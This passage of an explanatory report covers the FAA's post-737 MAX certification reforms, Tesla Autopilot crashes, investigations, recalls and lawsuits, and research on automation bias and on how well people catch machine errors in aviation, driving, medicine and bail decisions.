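Congress changed the system in December 2020 but still lets the FAA delegate, since the agency has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner itself. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and penalizes managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose information about systems that can override a pilot's commands or move the controls without pilot input. Before the FAA delegates decisions on a critical new design feature, it must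 check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

A 2024 FAA rule also requires large aircraft makers to run a formal safety management system. During the grounding, the FAA stopped letting Boeing sign off each new MAX as fit to fly, and it did the checks itself for almost six years. In September 2025 it returned part of that work to Boeing, with company and government inspectors taking alternate weeks.

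## Tesla Autopilot

Tesla did not need a regulator's approval to release Autopilot in October 2015, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, whereas the FAA had to certify the 737 MAX before it could carry passengers. Tesla borrowed the name from the aircraft system, which also leaves a human in charge. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps to a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The system only assists the driver, who must stay ready to take over.

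Full Self-Driving is a separate Tesla product that also handles city streets and junctions. Despite its name, it still relied on a watchful driver in November 2023, as Autopilot did. That month, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving struck and killed Johna Story, 71, who was directing traffic around an earlier crash on an Arizona highway. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, is investigating Full Self-Driving separately because it may fail to detect when glare, dust or fog has impaired its cameras.

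### Steering the car and checking on the driver

Early Autopilot cars had a forward-facing camera, a radar and ultrasonic sensors. Machine-learning software picked out lane markings and other vehicles in the camera images. Other code combined these detections with the radar and ultrasonic readings to steer, accelerate and brake.

The car checked whether the driver was paying attention by measuring small turning forces on the steering wheel. It usually registered a resting hand but could miss a very light touch. This was a weak proxy for attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) made that criticism and also objected to how long drivers could go without touching the wheel.

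| | First warning, with no hands detected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla software in May 2016, above 45 mph | After 1 to 5 minutes | Two chimes, a final message, then the car slowed to a stop |
| Tesla software in March 2018, above 45 mph behind another car on a divided highway | After 3 minutes | Chimes 15 and 25 seconds later, then the car slowed to a stop |
| United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems, due in 2018 | After 15 seconds | The system switches off after 1 minute |

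At 65 mph, a car travels more than three miles in three minutes.

Drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever the camera could see lane markings. The owner's manual said Autosteer was only for highways with entry and exit ramps and no cross traffic, so using it on an ordinary road was overreach by the driver, but Tesla's design allowed it. Tesla's software already used map data to classify roads and limit the car's speed, and the company could have used the same data to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads. In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. By 2020 it had classified Tesla's response as unacceptable.

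### Stopped vehicles and crossing traffic

Autopilot was best at following moving traffic. Stationary objects were harder to handle because radar also picks up signs, bridges and parked cars beside the road, and braking for all of them would be dangerous. When Tesla's camera software could not classify an object as a vehicle, the car would brake automatically only if both the camera and the radar detected the object.

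Tesla had designed its collision warnings and emergency braking to prevent rear-end crashes by detecting slow or stopped vehicles ahead in the same lane. A truck crossing the road shows its side rather than its rear. In NHTSA's track tests, a Tesla avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither it nor a Mercedes responded effectively to crossing vehicles. None of the companies NHTSA asked had designed the emergency braking in their models up to 2016 to handle crossing traffic.

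Autopilot could fail to stop even for a stationary vehicle in its own lane, as it did in Culver City, California, in January 2018. A Tesla on Autopilot was following another car towards a parked fire truck. When the car ahead changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated towards the truck and hit it at 31 mph. The collision warning sounded about half a second before impact, when the Tesla was roughly 22 feet away, and the emergency brakes did not activate. The driver reported no injuries.

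### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was using Autopilot in a Model S on a divided highway with side roads near Williston, Florida. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph above the speed limit, and passed underneath. The impact tore off the roof and killed him.

Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time it detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime. Touching the wheel restarted the warning sequence, so he could keep Autopilot running with a few seconds of contact at a time.

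The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash. The Tesla's software never detected the truck, and its driver did not brake or steer. His last recorded action, almost two minutes earlier, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, and could not establish why he was inattentive.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of the car driver, who relied too much on the automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system on a road it was not meant for.

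NHTSA had already closed an inquiry covering 43,781 Teslas in January 2017 without finding a defect. It found no case in which the systems had failed to work as designed. The NTSB agreed with NHTSA about what the software did but objected to the design, which depended on the driver's constant attention without effectively checking for it.

In September 2016, four months after the Williston crash, Tesla shortened some of the warning intervals and began locking drivers out of Autosteer after repeated warnings. But a similar crash happened in March 2019, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the driver died.

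### Mountain View, 2018

In Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a car into danger itself, rather than failing to react to another driver's mistake as it had in Williston. On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple was driving to work in a Model X. A left exit split from the highway ahead of him, leaving a widening triangle of pavement between the lanes that ended at a concrete barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the car's data.

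| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | The Tesla follows another car at about 65 mph. |
| 5.9 seconds | Autosteer turns left into the triangle, 560 feet from the barrier. The car detects no hands on the wheel. |
| 3.9 seconds | Autopilot no longer detects a car ahead and accelerates from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75. |
| 0 seconds | The Tesla hits the damaged cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph. Neither the car nor the driver has braked, and no collision warning has sounded. |

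One of the painted lines bordering the triangle was badly worn. Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost track of the lane briefly, or had followed the clearer line on the left. Bright sunlight was also shining towards the camera, but investigators could not determine whether it had any effect.

The driver had told family and a friend that Autopilot steered towards the barrier at this spot, and the car had recorded two similar swerves in the previous four weeks. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he corrected the steering within two seconds. On the day of the crash, a game was open on his phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with playing it online. Investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone.

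Autopilot had warned the driver to put his hands on the wheel earlier in the trip, but not during the last 15 minutes. In the final minute, it detected no hands on the wheel for about 26 seconds, well within the three minutes it allowed.

The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering error and the driver's failure to respond. It blamed that failure on distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. It also criticized Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver. Another car had crushed the protective cushion in front of the barrier 11 days earlier, and California had not replaced it. The investigators concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

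This case supports both sides of the argument about Autopilot. The driver had good reason to watch the road at that spot, so his responsibility is hard to deny. But his earlier corrections show that an attentive driver could easily have prevented the crash, which makes it important for the car to detect inattention.

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

In August 2021, after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles, NHTSA opened a second investigation. It reviewed 956 reported crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows:

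| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver turned off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
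| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

NHTSA considered the 467 crashes in the first three rows relevant. Thirteen of them were fatal, killing 14 people. The total of 29 fatal crashes includes some in which Autopilot was not on, so it is not a count of deaths due to Autopilot.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. In 82% of the crashes with usable data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. One fatal crash, in Virginia in July 2023, again involved a truck turning across a highway.

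These figures alone do not prove that Autopilot made drivers less attentive, because they leave out drivers who looked up in time, and inattentive people crash ordinary cars too. NHTSA also had evidence about Autopilot's design from its own tests and from other carmakers. Many of the drivers who crashed had passed Tesla's attention checks. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then turned Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. Other companies' systems let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA also thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust, whereas competitors used words such as "assist".

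NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that inspired confidence. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. The agency had found no defect in 2017, but by 2024 it was treating predictable misuse as part of the defect.

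### The recall and its effect

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, after NHTSA presented its findings to the company. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars in the United States, nearly every Tesla with Autosteer. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* lists the affected component as the vehicle software, in all versions of Autosteer before the fix. In its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla describes the recall as voluntary and says that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

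Tesla sent the fix over the air, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The update added controls and alerts to encourage drivers to keep paying attention. According to a January 2026 filing with NHTSA, 2,007,492 cars, or about 99%, had received the fix.

In April 2024, on the day it closed the main investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had been adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites concerns from early tests and 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury. Owners had to opt in to part of the fix, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Twenty crashes among two million cars cannot show whether the update reduced the risk, because NHTSA did not know how many crashes to expect without it.

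### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known lawsuit over Autopilot concerns a bystander who had never agreed to Autopilot's warnings. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and badly injured him. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* wrongly places the person who died inside the Tesla.

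McGee settled separately. At the trial in Miami, Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control. Lawyers for Angulo and for Benavides's family argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant's conduct rather than compensate a victim. Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of Tesla's total of about $243 million.

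Tesla said it would appeal the verdict. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn it, so Tesla's next step was a federal appeals court.

### The name in California

A lawsuit in California alleged that Tesla's advertising had convinced Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, that his Model S "would drive itself". He died in February 2023 when the car hit a fire truck at about 70 mph on a highway in Contra Costa County. Autopilot had been on for roughly 12 minutes. His brother, in the passenger seat, was seriously injured.

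Tesla replied that Mendoza Martinez had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let the claims go forward, ruling that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and that the plaintiffs could sue over statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, including one that a car with Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver. The judge did not decide whether the name had misled Mendoza Martinez. Carscoops reports that Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, so no jury decided the question.

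California's Department of Motor Vehicles had also accused Tesla of false advertising in its marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, after a hearing, the department adopted a judge's decision that the marketing was misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. It dropped the threat in February 2026 because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there.

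### A driver's foot on the accelerator

A driver's statement that Autopilot was on is not enough to show that it caused a crash. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and went through the front wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been engaged. Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued Tesla and Butler within a week, as Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*.

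NTSB investigators later found that Butler had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This strongly supports Tesla on the immediate cause, since the driver was controlling the speed. But it may not end the lawsuit, because McGee was also pressing the accelerator and the Miami jury still assigned a third of the fault to Tesla.

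### Warnings and misuse

Tesla's main defence is that it told drivers what to do. The manual for the Mountain View car contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. Before first using Autosteer, a driver had to accept a message that it did not make the car autonomous. Each time the system came on, it displayed a reminder to keep hands on the wheel. Adults who ignore such clear instructions bear much of the responsibility for what happens.

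The warnings relied on drivers to supervise automation that rarely fails, which experiments have long found people do poorly. Tesla also knew from its cars' data that some drivers went for minutes without touching the wheel. Once a manufacturer can see that customers predictably misuse a product, adding another paragraph to the manual is a weak response, especially if the company can change the product with a software update. The warnings also don't excuse harm to a bystander such as Benavides, who never saw them.

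### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla also argues that Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures mean that driving with Autopilot was about six times as safe as driving a Tesla without it and nine times as safe as the US average.

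The comparison with the US average is unreliable because the two figures cover different sets of crashes. NHTSA says Tesla's figures mostly cover crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Suppose two equally safe fleets each have 100 police-recorded crashes. If one company counts all 100 and the other counts only the 18 in which an airbag deployed, the second company's cars will appear more than five times as safe. Tesla can also miss serious crashes if a car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

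Comparing Teslas driven with and without Autopilot avoids most of the counting problem, but the two sets of miles are driven on different roads. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile because they have no pedestrians or cars turning across traffic. In an invented example, Autopilot has no effect on safety, and every car crashes once per 5 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere.

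| Per 100 million miles | Motorway miles | Other miles | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 90 million | 10 million | 18 + 10 = 28 | 3.6 million |
| Without Autopilot | 20 million | 80 million | 4 + 80 = 84 | 1.2 million |

Autopilot looks three times as safe here only because of where people use it. Tesla reports a larger gap, so the kind of road may not explain all of it. A fair comparison would also have to account for weather and differences between drivers.

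The statistics also measure the software and the driver together. When the Mountain View driver twice pulled his car back from the barrier, Tesla would have counted no crash. A low crash rate could mean that Autopilot drives well, or that attentive drivers correct its mistakes.

The same gaps in the data limit what Tesla's critics can show. NHTSA did not rely on crash counts to compare Tesla with its competitors, because most competitors learn about crashes from customers' claims rather than automatically from the car, and so may hear of fewer. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report both crashes and the miles driven with systems like Autopilot on. NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021, but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate.

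## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Tesla, Boeing and the makers of the court and hospital products all relied on a person to notice when the machine was wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots would begin correcting an unwanted MCAS movement within four seconds. Psychologists doubted this arrangement long before most of these products went on sale, and researchers have since tested it on students, pilots, doctors and drivers.

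### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge drew mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

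Even a highly motivated person cannot attentively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert people to a fault, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. The machine can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

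Taking over from the machine is even harder. Physical skills fade without use, so a once-skilled operator may overcorrect and make the process swing above and below its target. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from a computer has no such preparation, and has to step in when something unusual is already happening. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

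Her paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it does not measure how often people fail. She also worried that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned by doing the work by hand, which the next generation would not have.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

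*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It was right about 88 events, failed to announce six, and was wrong about another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Skitka gives a fuller account of the study in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

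| | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 40% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed almost none. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

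On average, the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in it does not explain their errors. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still increased correct responses by five in every 100 events. The students gained about 11 correct responses when the aid was right and lost about six when it failed. If a mistake on one of the 12 failures did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the aid would do more harm than good, which a designer who looked only at overall accuracy would not see.

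Professionals make the same errors as students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found both errors among experts and novices, and in teams and individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute the errors largely to attention. People become complacent about an automated task mostly when other tasks compete with it, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiment. Checking the instruments does not always prevent errors, because some people look directly at a contradictory reading without taking it in, and others notice it but trust the machine more.

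### Doctors given wrong answers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw a suggestion for each one and were told it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

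| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. That group had only five people, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

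A randomized trial from 2025 found a smaller effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both got sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. But the trial was small and used written cases, and a doctor with a real patient could order another test.

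### When accurate advice changes the decision

A reasonably accurate score can also mislead a person. A judge deciding on bail estimates the risk of releasing a defendant, then weighs that risk against the defendant's liberty. Defenders of risk scores generally assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how the judge weighs risk against liberty.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this assumption on 2,140 people recruited online. About half considered real bail cases. The rest considered applications for home improvement loans and were asked to imagine that the loans came from a government programme to help people on low incomes. Some participants saw a risk score and others did not, and within each of these groups some estimated risks while others made decisions. Green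 and Chen gave the two tasks to different people because estimating a risk would itself make people think harder about risk. They then used the average estimate for each case as a proxy for the risk the decision-makers perceived.

In the loan cases, seeing the score made people's estimates of default risk more accurate and lowered the average from 38.5% to 24.3%. The refusal rate stayed about the same (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it), though the lower estimates should have reduced it, because participants also became more cautious. When they thought an applicant had a 30% risk of default, they refused the loan 8.7% of the time without a score and 18.8% with one. In simulations, the refusal rate dropped to 14.9% if the score changed only people's estimates, but was 23.2% if it also made them more cautious.

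In the bail cases, the score led people to detain fewer of the defendants they saw as low risk and more of those they saw as high risk. The overall detention rate fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.1%, but it fell more for white defendants, so the racial gap grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points.

Giving more weight to risk is not necessarily a mistake, and some legislators would welcome it. But nobody chose this shift, and the participants did not seem to notice it. Those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not see it. The experiment used members of the public, and one group judged the risks while another made the decisions, so it is better evidence that such a shift can happen than of how large it would be in a courtroom.

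### Drivers who see the danger

Test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) cast doubt on a view common among makers of driver assistance, that attention is a matter of where drivers look and whether they hold the wheel. Seventy-six drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly for about half an hour. Then the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane, and the automation did not respond.

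Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility for supervising it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but did not prevent these crashes. After the car had driven well for half an hour, many drivers apparently expected it to deal with the object. Drivers on a test track may also be slower to believe a danger is real.

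An attention monitor can therefore detect a driver who is looking at a phone, but it would not have flagged these 21 drivers. The wheel sensors in Tesla's cars detected even less, only whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel.

### Skills without practice

Bainbridge predicted that people who stop doing a task will lose the skill to take it over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. But without the usual displays, they made more frequent and more serious mistakes in the mental tasks of keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments.

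Bainbridge seems to have been too pessimistic about hand skills and right about mental ones, at least for these pilots. Those whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This suggests that mental skills depend partly on whether a pilot keeps following the flight while the computer flies it. But the researchers had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so they could not tell how much skill each had lost.

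The best-known evidence of *deskilling* in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The margin of error on the six-point drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

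Other explanations are more plausible. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, which may have left doctors tired or hurried. The biggest problem for the deskilling explanation is that even with the AI switched on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, less than they had found without it before. Something besides lost skill may have lowered detection in both groups. Three months is long enough for doctors to get used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen, but it is a short time for someone who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill.

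A stronger test would randomly assign doctors, not patients, to work with or without the AI for a year, then have all of them examine patients without it.

### Ignoring good advice

People also disregard machines that are right. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked 1,888 people to predict outcomes in bail and loan cases. Those who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. In the bail cases, they achieved only 46% of the improvement they would have made by copying the score every time.

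Participants also used the score unevenly. When it was higher than people's usual estimate, they went about halfway towards it for black defendants, but only about an eighth of the way for white defendants. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, found that their participants responded even less to algorithmic advice, changing their predictions in only 7% of cases.

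Real officials also pay selective attention to a machine's output. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), a study of transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Alert fatigue is another form of selective attention. Judges, too, often override risk scores.

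Overriding is useful if people can tell when to do it. In the 2019 experiment, Green and Chen found that participants could not judge how accurate the score was under any condition. Professionals with more information sometimes can. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-maltreatment hotline where a software fault had given staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, probably because they had other information about the family. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges and found that some judges' overrides improved on the algorithm. These judges gave more weight to aggravating circumstances, while the less successful judges tended to jail people for having an address in another state, which did little to predict their risk.

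Workload may help explain why these results differ from those of the flight experiments, if it matters as much as Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests. A caseworker discussing one family has time to find a reason to disagree, while a student tracking a target or a pilot with several alarms sounding may not. This may also be why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence so far that judges rely on scores too much.

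### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most successful change in the 2019 experiment was to make people record their own prediction before they saw the score, then let them revise it. The table shows the share of the gap between unaided people and the score alone that each arrangement closed.

| | Bail cases | Loan cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score shown from the start | 46% | 68% |
| Own prediction first, then the score | 60% | 82% |
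| Score shown, then the true outcome after each case | 1% | 33% |

Judging first also cut the racial difference in the score's influence by about four-fifths. Part of the benefit came from learning, since participants' own predictions, made before they saw the score for a case, were better than those of people who never saw any scores. But accuracy was only about 1% higher than when people saw the score immediately. Radiologists were also supposed to read mammograms unaided before turning on CAD's marks, and that didn't guarantee good results. A driver with two seconds to react doesn't have time to judge first.

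Telling participants the true outcome after each case made their predictions worse. Because an outcome either happens or does not, many participants responded by predicting 0% or 100% when a figure in between would have been more accurate. Courts also could not give feedback this quickly.

Green and Chen found that listing the factors behind a score did not make people's predictions more accurate. Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, some of which were irrelevant to the diagnosis, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two losses could have been due to chance.

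In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people who saw a model's stated confidence followed the model more when that confidence was high, but their final answers were no more accurate. Being more cautious when confidence is low helps only if the person has relevant knowledge that the model lacks. The confidence figure must also be right, and a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer.

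*Training and a second person.* Skitka ran another flight experiment with 144 students, 48 of them on their own and 96 in pairs. Some received ordinary training, some learned that they must verify every instruction, and others also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. With six wrong instructions to resist, the groups followed:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
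|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third. Telling people to verify reduced them by less, and that reduction could have been due to chance. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference, and neither did a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors. That makes sense, because a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has no cue to look for an event the machine missed. The doctors in Pakistan also had training, but faulty advice still misled many of them.

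Bainbridge suggested that operators keep in practice by controlling the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or by using a simulator where that was too risky. She warned that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so operators need general strategies for finding out what is wrong as well as drills for known emergencies. Casner's results suggest using some of the practice time to navigate and to diagnose faults without the usual displays. Bainbridge thought no amount of practice would prepare operators for failures that unfold within seconds. She wrote that the response to these had to be automatic and reliable, and that engineers should not build the system if they could not achieve this and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.
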